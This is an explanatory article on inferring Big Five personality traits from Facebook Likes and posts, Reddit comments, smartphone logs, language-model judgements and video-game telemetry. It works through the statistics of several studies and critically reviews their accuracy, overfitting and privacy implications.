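# Inferring personality traits from online and game behaviour: methods, accuracy, privacy and manipulation

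## What is a personality trait, and what does it mean to infer one?

Personality inference means estimating a person's character traits, such as how outgoing or anxious they are, from records of what they do. Those records can be social network posts, phone usage logs, moves in a video game or messages to a chatbot. The person fills in no questionnaire and may not know about the estimate. Psychologists use such estimates to study personality. Companies are interested in them because messages tailored to someone's personality might be more persuasive, though researchers still dispute this.

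*A scoping review on innovative methods for personality observation* (Mosca, Continisio and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that found 33 signs of personality in LinkedIn profiles. An artistic background photo or a list of several spoken languages pointed to openness to experience, and an up-to-date profile with a short résumé pointed to conscientiousness. Software that counts such signs on a stranger's profile and outputs a conscientiousness score has inferred a trait. Whether the score is any good depends on what a trait is and what the score can be checked against.

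### Traits and the Big Five

Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues (2021), in *Personality Trait Stability and Change*, define traits as fairly lasting patterns in how people think, feel, strive and behave that set one person apart from another. Someone who shouts in most traffic jams, year after year, probably has a trait, whereas someone who shouts in just one is only angry at the time. The definition is also comparative. A highly extraverted person is more extraverted than most other people, so a trait score means little without other people's scores to compare it with.

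The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *Traits and Types* notes that dictionaries contain thousands of words for traits. Psychologists have spent decades shortening the list, and the best-known result is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each is a scale on which everyone has a position, with most people near the middle.

In *Act frequency signatures of the Big Five* (2017), Chapman and Goldberg examined which of 400 everyday behaviours went with each of the Big Five traits. Some of the matches are obvious, but others are odd and would have been hard to predict.

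| Trait | What it covers | An everyday act that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, feeling for art, imagination | Lounging around the house without clothes on |
| Conscientiousness | Order, productiveness, responsibility | Procrastinating less |
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy | Telling dirty jokes |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respect, trust | Singing in the shower |
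| Neuroticism | Anxiety, low mood, volatile emotions | Taking tranquillisers |

### How a questionnaire produces a score

Researchers usually measure the Big Five by asking people about themselves. *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, by Soto and John, introduced a widely used questionnaire developed from an older, shorter one. It has 60 short statements that complete the phrase "I am someone who", and people rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Each trait has twelve statements, six describing a high level of the trait and six a low level. For extraversion, these include "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet". Researchers score a trait by reversing the ratings on the six low statements, so that a 2 becomes a 4, and then averaging all twelve. Because the statements are balanced, people don't get high scores just by agreeing with everything. Someone who answers 4 to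 all 60 gets 3.0 on every trait, the midpoint of the scale.

An extraversion score of 4.0 is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score. In Soto and John's sample of 1,000 adult internet users, the average was 3.23 and the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, was 0.80. A score of 4.0 is therefore about one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly five in six people's scores if the scores follow a bell curve.

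Researchers usually judge how reliable these scores are by using the correlation, written r. It is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated, 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly, and negative when one rises as the other falls. Soto and John had 110 students repeat the BFI-2 after eight weeks, and the two sets of trait scores correlated at .76 to .84. They also checked whether the twelve answers for each trait were consistent with one another, using a coefficient called alpha that normally falls between 0 and 1. Alpha was .83 or higher for every trait.

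People's ratings of their own personality roughly match the ratings given by those who know them well. When 184 students each had a friend, partner or other close acquaintance rate them on the BFI-2, self-ratings and peer ratings correlated at .56 on average. Agreement was highest for extraversion (.69) and lowest for openness (.42), perhaps because curiosity is harder for others to see than talkativeness.

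These figures come from English-speaking samples and the full questionnaire, and they do not always hold for other versions. In *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms*, which used a Chinese version, alpha was only .60 for extraversion and .62 for openness. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* reports good figures for most of the five traits but weak ones for some narrower scales within them, such as trust. The questionnaire also has 30-item and 15-item short forms, but its home page, Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, recommends the full version for most studies because it is more reliable. Unreliable scores also limit how accurately a model can predict them.

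Personality traits change over the years. Bleidorn and colleagues put the correlation between trait scores ten years apart at .4 to .6, and at around .2 across thirty years or more. In *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?*, the average correlation over six years was .56, which is within the expected range. Findings differ on when traits stabilise. The 2021 review by Bleidorn and colleagues found that stability rises through middle adulthood and peaks around age 60. A later and larger synthesis, *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), pooled stability data on 178,503 people and found little increase after 25. On either account, an estimate from last year's data should still hold reasonably well, but one from a teenager's old posts is more likely to be out of date.

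### Why behaviour carries traces of traits

If a trait is partly a pattern of behaviour, behaviour should reveal it almost by definition. One school of thought goes further and treats a trait as a summary of how often someone does certain things. On that view, "Mary is arrogant" means Mary does arrogant things more often than other people.

People leave some of these traces on purpose, such as a profile picture, and others without thinking, such as an outdated profile. The deliberate traces can still be informative. The LinkedIn study drew on signalling theory, which holds that a signal tends to be accurate when it takes time or effort to produce and is hard to fake. Learning three languages, for example, takes longer than adding "creative" to a list of skills.

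A single act reveals very little. Elleman and colleagues searched 200 everyday behaviours for the ten most closely tied to each trait. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reports that the average correlations for these ten ranged from .18 for emotional stability (the opposite end of neuroticism) to .36 for extraversion. The typical act is more weakly correlated, since these were the best ten out of 200. Some acts are also linked to more than one trait. Planning a party was associated with both extraversion and agreeableness, so a party planner could be high on either.

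Adding acts together helps because their accidents cancel out. Someone may skip a party because of a cold, but nobody has a cold for a whole year. The gain is easy to calculate. Suppose each act correlates with the trait at a, and any two acts correlate with each other at c. Then the sum of k acts correlates with the trait at

r = k·a / √(k + k(k − 1)·c)

If acts each correlate only a = .20 with a trait and have nothing in common except that trait, they correlate c = .04 with each other. A combined score from ten such acts correlates .54 with the trait, and one from a hundred correlates .90. This is why digital data are promising: a phone or a game records thousands of acts without extra effort.

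Real behaviours share causes besides the trait, such as age, working hours or the kind of phone someone owns. If those shared causes raise c, the average correlation between acts, from .04 to .14, the total of a hundred acts correlates only .52 with the trait, and adding more acts cannot raise that above .53. More data of the same kind therefore does not always give a better estimate. A different kind of data, affected by different shared causes, may help more.

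There is decent evidence that everyday behaviour is consistent enough to use in inferring traits. *Personality in Its Natural Habitat*, an earlier study of 96 students, used a portable device to record snippets of each person's day and found several behaviours associated with the Big Five. *‘Personality in Its Natural Habitat’ Revisited*, by Tackman, Baranski and colleagues, returned to the question with pooled samples totalling 462 people. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* used 28,692 days of phone data from 780 people, recording how often and how long each person used each app. A model with six days of data per person could then match new data to the right person 35.8% of the time from how often they opened apps, and 38.5% of the time from how long they used them. Random guessing would succeed about once in 780 tries. However, a model can recognise someone by their phone use without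 learning anything about their personality, such as whether they are shy.

### From behaviour to a trait estimate

Nearly all the methods, whatever the data, follow the same four steps. Researchers begin by collecting behaviour from a group of people who have also filled in a personality questionnaire. They then turn the behaviour into numbers, known as features: calls per day, minutes in each app, the share of words that refer to other people. Next they fit a model, which in the simplest case is a weighted sum:

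estimated extraversion = w₀ + w₁ × (calls per day) + w₂ × (minutes in chat apps) + …

A computer picks the weights that bring the estimates as close as possible to the self-report scores. Finally, the researchers run the model on people whose data were not used to set the weights and compare its estimates with those people's questionnaire scores. A result without this out-of-sample test deserves very little trust.

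Here is an invented example of that test, with five new people and their extraversion scores.

| Person | Self-report score | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Ben | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Chloe | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Dev | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Eva | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The correlation depends on each person's distance from the average in each column (3.0 for the first, 3.1 for the second). Multiplying each person's two distances together and adding up the results gives 0.25. The squared distances add up to 2.5 in the first column and 0.26 in the second. Dividing 0.25 by √(2.5 × 0.26), or about 0.81, gives r = .31.

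Squaring r gives the variance explained, here about .10. The inferred scores capture a tenth of the differences between these people and miss the other nine tenths. The table shows what that feels like in practice. The model has Eva right as the most extraverted of the five, but it puts Dev last when he should be second. Its estimates also huddle around the middle, which is what a model does when its evidence is weak. In a large group, an r of .31 would place people on the correct side of the average about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin. (Five people keep the arithmetic short. As evidence, a correlation from five people is close to worthless, and real tests need hundreds.)

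A model needs to be tested on people it was not fitted to. If it has as many adjustable weights as people, it can usually reproduce every person's score exactly, even if the features are coin flips, but that perfect fit will vanish on anyone else. Questionnaire designers face the same problem. Soto and John chose their 60 statements using one sample and reported only basic results from it, because the selection might have inflated them. They ran the main checks on 1,470 other people.

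Testing a model on new days from the same people is not enough either. The phone study shows that a model can often recognise someone from a week of app use, so a model trained on Ana's earlier data could recognise her and return her old score without detecting extraversion.

Because the model is trained to predict self-report scores, an inferred trait is an estimate of how someone would have answered a questionnaire. If people rate themselves too favourably on questionnaires, an accurate model will reproduce that bias. Testing a model only against self-reports cannot show that its estimates of people's personalities are more accurate than their own.

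### Moods, market segments and Myers-Briggs types

People often confuse trait inference with sentiment analysis, which classifies a piece of text by the emotion or opinion in it. Trait inference describes lasting characteristics of a person, while the sentiment of their messages can change within a day. Sentiment can still be useful evidence of a trait, since someone whose messages are gloomy for years may well score high on neuroticism.

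Inferring a trait from behaviour needs care, however. In *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality*, Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2019) counted emotional words in more than 3,000 tweets by Bill Gates. The gap between positive and negative tweets narrowed after about 1,500 tweets, which they suggested could mark two periods in his personality. That conclusion seems premature, because a change in subject or in who helps draft the tweets could produce the same curve, and they had no personality score for Gates to compare it with.

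Customer segmentation is also different from trait inference. A shop that groups its customers into "young parents in the suburbs" or "people who buy wine on Fridays" is sorting them by demographics or purchases. It chooses the groups for convenience and judges them by whether they help it sell things, not by whether they are true. A trait estimate can be wrong, because it can be checked against the person's own questionnaire score. Marketers can also build segments from inferred traits, in which case errors in the trait estimates carry over to the segments.

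The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types through four either/or choices, such as introvert or extravert. Programmers are drawn to these types because people post their own online, which provides free labels. *Using social media and personality traits to assess software developers' emotional polarity* mentions both Myers-Briggs and the Big Five, and chooses the Big Five as one of the most accepted models.

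The main problem with personality types is that they split each trait at the midpoint. Most people score near the middle, so a small change in their answers can move them to the other side. If each of the four Myers-Briggs scales had a retest correlation of about .80, like the BFI-2, and scores followed a bell curve centred on the midpoint, about one person in five would switch letters on any given scale at the second sitting. If the four scales also varied independently, about 60% of people would get a different type. Splitting also loses information, because mild and extreme introverts get the same letter. For bell-shaped scores, it reduces a trait's correlation with anything else by a fifth, so an r of .40 becomes .32 and the variance explained drops from 16% to 10%. Myers-Briggs also has no counterpart to neuroticism, so a model that predicts its types cannot measure how anxious someone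 is.

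## How is personality predicted from social network and phone data?

It used to be slow and expensive to find thousands of people who would fill in a personality questionnaire and share their digital footprint, the record left by using a service. The Facebook app myPersonality, which David Stillwell and Michal Kosinski developed and which ran from 2007 to 2012, made it easy. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) describes how users took real personality tests, saw their results immediately, and could donate their profile, posts and Likes to research. Much of what psychologists know about inferring traits online comes from the app's users.

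### Facebook Likes

A Like is a click that shows approval of a page, such as a band's or a brand's. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) tested how much they could infer about people from Likes alone. They put the Likes into a table with a row for each person, a column for each page, and a 1 wherever the person had liked the page. The invented example below has six people and four pages, and its last column gives each person's self-report score for openness.

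| Person | Poetry | Art museum | Football | Pickup trucks | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Gus | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Hana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Ivo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Jo | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Karl | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

With four pages, a computer could fit a weighted sum directly to the page columns. The real table had almost as many pages as people, which was too many for a reliable fit, so Kosinski and colleagues first compressed it with singular value decomposition (SVD).

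SVD replaces the page columns with a smaller number of new columns, called components. Each component is a weighted sum of the pages. The computer chooses weights whose squares add up to 1 and that make the sum of people's squared scores on the component as large as possible. In the example, the best weights are ½ for every page. Everyone likes two pages, so everyone scores 1, and the six squared scores add up to 6. This component measures how many pages a person likes.

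The computer then looks for another component by the same rule, but this one must not repeat the page-count component. This means that the products of the two sets of weights, page by page, must add up to zero. The best weights are now +½ for poetry and the art museum and −½ for football and pickup trucks. Farah and Gus score 1, Hana and Ivo score 0, and Jo and Karl score −1, so the squares add up to 4. We can call this the arts component. The computer had no information about what the pages were, and grouped poetry with the museum because the same people tended to like both.

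The squares of the entries in the original table add up to 12, and the two components account for 10 of that, or 83%. The lost detail includes the difference between Hana and Ivo, who have no page in common but now have identical scores on both components.

The last step is to fit the usual weighted sum, a method called regression. The page-count component is equal for all six people, so it can't help to tell them apart. The line that best fits the arts component is

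estimated openness = 3.5 + 0.8 × (arts score)

This gives 4.3 for Farah and Gus, 3.5 for Hana and Ivo, and 2.7 for Jo and Karl. It also works for newcomers, even if nobody in the table has the same likes. Lara likes only the art museum, so her arts score is ½ and her estimated openness is 3.9.

The real table had 58,466 rows, one for each volunteer from the United States, and 55,814 columns. It held about 10 million Likes, so roughly 99.7% of its cells were empty. Kosinski and colleagues kept the top 100 components. They then divided the people into ten groups and predicted each group's scores with a model fitted to the other nine.

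The correlation between inferred and self-report scores was .43 for openness and .40 for extraversion. Combining the paper's figures with the range for the Big Five in *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a later review, gives .29 or .30 for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Age was much easier to predict, with a correlation of .75.

Kosinski and colleagues pointed out that the .43 correlation for openness is close to .50, the correlation between people's openness scores when they took the questionnaire twice. They concluded that Likes are about as informative as the test. This comparison overstates how informative Likes are, because the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits and .50 is well below what the full BFI-2 achieves.

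Few of the useful Likes had an obvious link to the trait they predicted. People who liked "Hello Kitty", for example, tended to be high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. In a test on 500 people with at least 300 Likes each, predictions from a single random Like were slightly better than chance, and each further Like improved them by less than the one before. Half of the people in the main sample had 68 Likes or fewer.

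### From counting words to reading posts

Psychologists were counting words long before Facebook existed, usually with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). Its 2007 version sorts words into 64 categories that its makers chose by hand, such as family, anger or the body. If 80 of the 4,000 words someone has written are on the anger list, their anger score is 2%. Researchers then use the category scores as features in a model that predicts personality traits.

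Fixed word lists can only pick up differences that their writers thought of. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media*, Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) instead drew their vocabulary from the users' posts. They took 15.4 million status updates from about 75,000 myPersonality users who had each written at least 1,000 words, and counted the 24,530 words and short phrases that at least 1% of the users had used. Software also grouped words into 2,000 topics, such as the days of the week, based only on which words appeared in the same messages.

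Open-vocabulary analysis, which doesn't rely on preset word lists, found links that those lists missed. Talk of parties was one of the clearest signs of extraversion, but LIWC has social categories and none for parties. Introverts wrote more about anime and manga. Analysing phrases as well as single words also helped. People high in neuroticism used the phrase "sick of" more often, and it means something quite different from "sick".

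Schwartz and colleagues then fitted models to three quarters of the users and tested them on the remaining quarter. Predictions from LIWC categories correlated with self-report scores at .21 for neuroticism to .29 for openness and conscientiousness. With words, phrases and topics instead, the correlations ranged from .31 to .42, and adding the LIWC categories made no difference. For openness, switching from LIWC categories to words, phrases and topics raised the variance explained from 8% to 18%.

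Linking single words to personality takes a very large sample. When Schwartz and colleagues looked for words that distinguish men from women, they found no statistically reliable ones in a sample of 50 people, seven in a sample of 500, and 13,152 words and phrases in a sample of 50,000. Gender is much easier to predict than personality, so the links that small studies found between single words and personality were probably mostly noise.

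Counting words also ignores context, so the "bark" of a dog and the "bark" of a tree count as the same word. Text embeddings differ between the two. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a language model produces for a word or passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use these numbers as features in an ordinary regression, or they can fine-tune the language model, adjusting its internal weights until it outputs trait scores itself.

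In *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023) estimated personality from Reddit comments using a small version of BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia and books. They wrote to 9,475 members of fiction-writing communities on Reddit, and 1,105 filled in the BFI-2 questionnaire and let the researchers collect their comments. The researchers averaged the model's estimates from up to 100 comments per person. Among the fifth of users held back for testing, correlations between the estimates and questionnaire scores ranged from .26 for extraversion to .39 for openness and averaged .33.

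Schwartz and colleagues averaged about .35 with plain counts and about sixty times as many people. The platforms and questionnaires differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. But more sophisticated representations of text don't seem to have raised accuracy by much, and their main benefit may be that they need fewer people. Embedding methods average .39, according to a review cited by Simchon and colleagues.

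### Language models without training

All of these methods need questionnaire scores to learn from. Peters and Matz tried zero-shot use instead, which means asking a model for a judgement without giving it any examples of the task. They took 1,000 myPersonality users with at least 200 status updates each and gave each user's latest 200 to OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in batches of 20. They asked the models to "Rate the text on the Big Five personality dimensions" from 1 to 5, did this three times and averaged the ratings.

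Personality scores inferred by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average correlation of .29 with self-report scores. GPT-4 did slightly better than GPT-3.5 (.31 against .27), with correlations from .26 for conscientiousness to .33 for openness. Twenty posts were enough to achieve much of this accuracy. Models trained specifically on Facebook posts had reached .37 in earlier work, so zero-shot use was somewhat less accurate, but it was far easier, since anyone with a few hundred posts and access to a chatbot could do it.

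Later studies of language models have been less encouraging. In *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, now an old model, and four small open models whether each Big Five trait was present in student essays and in Facebook and Reddit texts. No combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable, and none beat the best older systems, which are right roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Longer prompts with detailed trait descriptions reduced the number of invalid answers but made the models too likely to say a trait was present. The test data was part of the problem, because half of the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer, which is very little evidence of personality.

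A follow-up, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), gave the models more text and a harder task. GPT-4 and three small open models had to fill in the BFI-2 as 125 myPersonality users would have, based on the users' posts. As a control, the models also filled it in without the posts. On openness, GPT-4's scores missed the real ones by an average of 0.58 points without the posts and 0.50 with them. Gemma, one of the small models, missed by only 0.47 without any posts.

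These users were unusually open, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, which helps explain Gemma's result. A model that rates everyone as fairly open will look accurate for this group even if it infers nothing about individuals. GPT-4 had a similar problem. When given users' posts, its average error was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users and 1.1 points for the least open quarter.

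These results mostly don't contradict Peters and Matz, because a modest correlation reduces the average error very little. Even at its best, a model with an r of .30 has a typical error that is √(1 − .30²) = 95% of the error from giving everyone the average score. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.75, the average error falls from about 0.60 to 0.57, which is very hard to detect with 125 people. So the posts probably contain some information, but too little to reproduce one person's answers.

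Neither study covers the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the open models had no more than about 8 billion parameters. There is no strong reason to expect newer models to do much better, though, because the trained models didn't get far above .40 either. That may be close to the highest accuracy that status updates allow.

It is also unclear what evidence the models use. One set of tests in *LEX-EC* (2026), an audit of zero-shot personality judgements, used posts in which students introduced themselves to their classmates. A student who mentioned sports and time with friends and family got "high extraversion". Another got "low extraversion", and the model's stated reason was that the post "does not include social or outgoing language". The second judgement happened to be right, but the absence of such language from a course introduction is weak evidence of introversion,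 and a model's explanation may not match what produced its answer.

### What people read

Most people on social networks read far more than they write. Simchon and colleagues wanted to know whether what people read also reflects their personality, partly because a tool that scores texts could warn people about advertisements that match their traits closely enough to suggest targeting.

The researchers had questionnaire scores for only 1,105 people, too few for this purpose, so they used their comment-based model to estimate the traits of 10,050 other Reddit users. They then picked one story that each user had commented on favourably, turned the stories into embeddings, and fitted a regression from the embeddings to the estimated traits. The resulting model predicts the personality of someone who would choose to read a given text.

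The model's predictions correlated .13 on average with the estimated traits, but those estimates came from another model. In the real test, against the BFI-2 questionnaire scores of the 939 people who also had usable reading data, the average correlation was .05. The model predicted only neuroticism (.11) and openness (.10) better than chance, and its predictions explained about 1% of the differences between people in each trait.

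Simchon and colleagues argue that the model is still useful for judging texts. They ran it on more than 1,500 political advertisements aimed at Facebook users in Britain, then picked 20 that it scored very high on openness and 20 that it scored very low. Fifty people rated the high-scoring ones as more open. This shows that the model and human readers roughly agree on which texts seem open, but not that open people prefer such advertisements or are persuaded by them. The stories people praise in comments are also only a rough guide to what they read, since most readers never comment.

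### Phones

Phone logs cover even people who post nothing on social media. For *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (2020), Stachl, Au and colleagues had volunteers in Germany install a research app on their own Android phones for 30 days and fill in a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The app logged calls, app launches, locations, music, photos, screen unlocks and battery charge. It recorded the length of text messages but not their content, and scrambled phone numbers so that the researchers could count contacts without identifying them.

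The 624 people in the final sample produced 25 million logged events. Stachl and colleagues turned these into 1,821 features, such as outgoing calls per day, the time of the first phone use each morning, and how much that time varied from day to day. With about three times as many features as people, a model can easily fit chance patterns, so they tested its predictions on people left out of training. They repeated the test with different splits of the sample and compared the results with predicting the average.

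The study's best models were random forests. A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees, each of which sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they make more than three outgoing calls a day or any calls after midnight. Unlike a weighted sum, a random forest can handle a feature that matters only in combination with another, and it did better on average in this study.

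The table shows the phone results alongside those Schwartz and colleagues got from Facebook posts. Unless marked otherwise, the words and habits are examples of those associated with a high score.

| Trait | Facebook posts: telling words | r | Phone logs: telling habits | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | "music", "art", "universe"; low scorers: "2day", "ur" | .42 | More photos, less use of sports news apps | .29 |
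| Conscientiousness | Low scorers: anger words | .35 | Earlier first and last use of the day, regular nights, weather apps and timers | .31 |
| Extraversion | "party", "love you"; low scorers: "computer", "reading" | .38 | More outgoing calls, more WhatsApp use | .37 |
| Agreeableness | Low scorers: anger words | .31 | None found | Not predicted |
| Neuroticism | "hate", "sick of", "depressed"; low scorers: "beach", "team", "blessed" | .31 | Call patterns, for one narrow part of the trait | Not predicted as a whole |

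Social network and phone data predict extraversion about equally well, which makes sense for a trait that is largely about contact with other people. The phone data did not predict agreeableness (r = .05), probably because kindness shows in what someone says on the phone, and the app recorded only that a call took place. Some of the signals for narrower traits were odder. For example, people who unplugged their phones when the battery was above about 60% scored higher on love of order.

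Communication data was the most useful for predicting traits, followed by app use and the daily rhythm of activity. Movement data added nothing to the predictions, although location traces are among the most sensitive records on a phone.

Such a model may not work as well for other people, places or periods. The volunteers were 24 years old on average, and 91% had finished the highest level of secondary school. Some of the most useful features were local, including use of an app for Munich's public transport, which helped to predict sense of duty but would be useless in other cities. Habits have also changed since the data collection ended in January 2018, and a count of phone calls may reveal less about people who now send voice messages. Stachl and colleagues consider their figures conservative, because more sensors and the content of messages would very likely improve the predictions.

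Studies of this kind have fairly similar accuracy. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis that found correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion.

### After Facebook closed its data

Around 2018, during the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, the creators of myPersonality withdrew the dataset, and Facebook shut off most of the access that had let outside apps gather such data. Di Cursi and colleagues report that a fragment with 10,000 entries from 250 people is still public on sites such as GitHub. Their 2026 test used the 125 people who had at least 25 posts.

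Researchers are still building and testing models on myPersonality status updates, which people wrote around 2010, when Facebook users were younger and wrote differently. For example, *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes a model called Chiron whose training data include myPersonality. A language model may also have been trained on the public fragment of the data, including the scores, so a good result on it might be partly due to memorisation.

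Reddit has become the main substitute because its comments are public. A dataset called PANDORA contains about 17 million of them. Its makers had no questionnaire of their own, so they searched for users who had posted their results from online personality tests. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) explains how they found Big Five scores for 1,608 users. They excluded scores from services that predict personality from text, because using those scores would have meant testing one model against another. The people in PANDORA are still an unusual group, since most people never take a personality test and post the result.

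*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that a language model fine-tuned on PANDORA to output continuous trait scores did significantly better than models that only classify people as high or low on a trait. The survey also lists a newer dataset of more than 11,000 users of the Chinese platform Weibo, labelled with Myers-Briggs types rather than Big Five scores.

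Researchers can instead ask people for their data. Under the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, users can request a copy of the data a platform holds about them and pass it on to researchers, but few do. In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), researchers invited 1,590 people who had answered a survey about TikTok to donate their records. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of those dropped out, probably because of privacy concerns. That leaves at most 227 people, too few for the methods that worked on Facebook.

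The copies of their data that users can get from platforms are also incomplete. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025) compares three platforms. YouTube provides a user's entire watch history but leaves out their likes, TikTok goes back about six months, and Instagram covers two weeks at most. Instagram's file is therefore too short for a model that requires a year of someone's viewing, even if the user cooperates.

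The platforms don't have this problem, because they hold the complete record for every user, including things no outside study has had at scale, such as how long someone lingers on a video. TikTok and Instagram also use it to infer users' interests, which are listed in the files from both companies. An interest is not a personality trait, though, and neither list shows that the companies estimate anyone's personality. Facebook registered a patent in 2014 on determining users' personality characteristics from their communications, but Simchon and colleagues, who cite it, say they don't know whether the company uses it.

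## What does the way someone plays a game reveal?

Games have two advantages for studying personality. Their telemetry, the log a game automatically keeps of what each player does, can include every door opened, every shot fired and every line of dialogue picked. Players also face much the same situations, which psychologists otherwise need a laboratory to arrange. Even so, the largest study of games made for entertainment found only weak signs of personality in how people played. Game-based assessments, which are games designed to measure traits, agree much better with questionnaires, though not all the reasons for this are strengths.

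### From a game's log to features

Raw telemetry is a long list of timed events, which researchers turn into roughly five kinds of features. The table shows these features for two invented players. Nina played for 60 minutes, and Omar finished in 20.

| Kind of feature | What the computer works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How often something happened | Nina opened 30 doors, Omar 15 |
| Rate | How often per minute | Nina 0.5 doors a minute, Omar 0.75 |
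| Route | Which optional places the player visited | Nina walked round a garden that the story doesn't require |
| Choice | Which of the available options the player took | Omar thanked a shopkeeper he could have insulted |
| Sequence | What followed what | Nina talks before she fights, Omar fights first |

Counts and rates can rank players differently. For example, Nina might open more doors than Omar in total, while Omar opens more per hour. A researcher who compares only counts will find Nina more active in almost every way, just because she played for longer.

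The order of a player's actions is harder to analyse than their counts. Two players who each talk four times and fight four times have identical counts, even if one of them always talks first. One method that captures order is a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a player is always in one of a few states that the log doesn't show, and that each state makes some actions more likely than others. The computer estimates the probability of each action in each state, and of each move between states, by finding the values that best fit the recorded actions. A researcher might label two of Nina's states "exploring" and "fighting". If she switches from exploring to fighting after 10% of her actions and Omar after 40%, those percentages are features that simple counts don't include.

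### Small samples and chance hits

In *Games as Personality Profiling Tools*, van Lankveld, Spronck and colleagues (2011) built a short adventure inside Neverwinter Nights, a fantasy role-playing game. Players try to stop the cause of a poisoning in a village and can take up or ignore two side stories. Forty-four Dutch speakers played for up to an hour and filled in a long Big Five questionnaire. The researchers drew 275 variables from the game log: 133 for lines of dialogue, 89 for movement, four for other acts, and 49 totals of these. They correlated each variable with each trait, found 189 significant correlations, and concluded that a game can produce an adequate personality profile.

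A correlation usually counts as significant when its p-value is below .05, meaning that if there were no real link, chance would produce a correlation at least that strong less than 5% of the time. This is a reasonable safeguard for a single test, but 275 variables and five traits make 1,375 tests. Even if the way people played were unrelated to their personality, about 5% of those tests, or 69, would be expected to give significant correlations.

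In this study, chance alone would give about twice that number, or about 137 hits. The weakest correlations that van Lankveld and colleagues counted were .251 and −.251. With 44 people, .251 is the cut-off for a test that looks for links in one direction only, and the usual cut-off for both directions is .297. Using the looser cut-off for both positive and negative links lets through 5% by chance in each direction.

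The 189 hits are also unevenly spread across the traits. Openness had 101, while conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism had 88 between them, fewer than the 110 expected by chance. The number of hits therefore gives no reason to think that play reflected those four traits. The 101 hits for openness may amount to a single finding, because people high in openness spent less time in the game, and a shorter game lowers nearly every count. Consistent with this, 91 of the 101 correlations were negative. Rates per minute would have shown whether openness had any other effect on how people played.

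*Player Profiling with Fallout 3* (Spronck, Balemans and van Lankveld, 2012) applied the same approach to a commercial game. Thirty-six students who had never played Fallout 3 spent up to 45 minutes on its opening, in which the player's character is born in an underground shelter, has a tenth birthday party and sits an aptitude test at 16. The study tested 192 variables against five traits, making 960 tests. Of these, 101 passed the same one-directional cut-off, and about 96 would be expected to pass by chance.

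Spronck and colleagues also fitted weighted sums of the variables, which explained 98% of the differences between people in openness, using 15 variables, and 100% in neuroticism, using 23. For the other traits the figure ran from 49% to 84%. With so few people, such high figures are a sign of overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its sample. Twenty-three columns of random numbers would explain about 66% of the differences among 36 people on average (23 divided by 35), and letting a computer choose the 23 from 192 columns, as happened here, would raise that figure. The researchers thought their correlations were "probably overfitting the data set", but they still concluded that the game could support a valid personality profile, which these results don't show.

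The most careful of the small studies, *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression* (Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr, 2023), analysed 62 people who had played a modified version of Fallout: New Vegas for 60 minutes, in a western-style town with up to 15 quests. The players then filled in questionnaires from seven sources, covering the Big Five, aggression and several other characteristics. The researchers converted counts to rates, trained random forests (the averaged decision trees that also worked best on phone data) on four fifths of the players, and tested the models on the rest.

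Only two of the Big Five traits passed the study's threshold for reporting. Players' actions explained 33% of the variance in openness, with people who sneaked around more scoring lower, and their dialogue choices explained 16% of the variance in agreeableness. The 33% corresponds to a correlation of about .57, which would be higher than any from Facebook or phones. But it comes from a fifth of the 62 players, or 12 people, so the margin of error runs from about 0 to .86. These were also the best of many results, and others made little sense. For instance, people who looted less scored higher on verbal aggression, and those who chose supportive dialogue were more inclined to undermine others. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that so many comparisons were bound to produce some significant results by chance.

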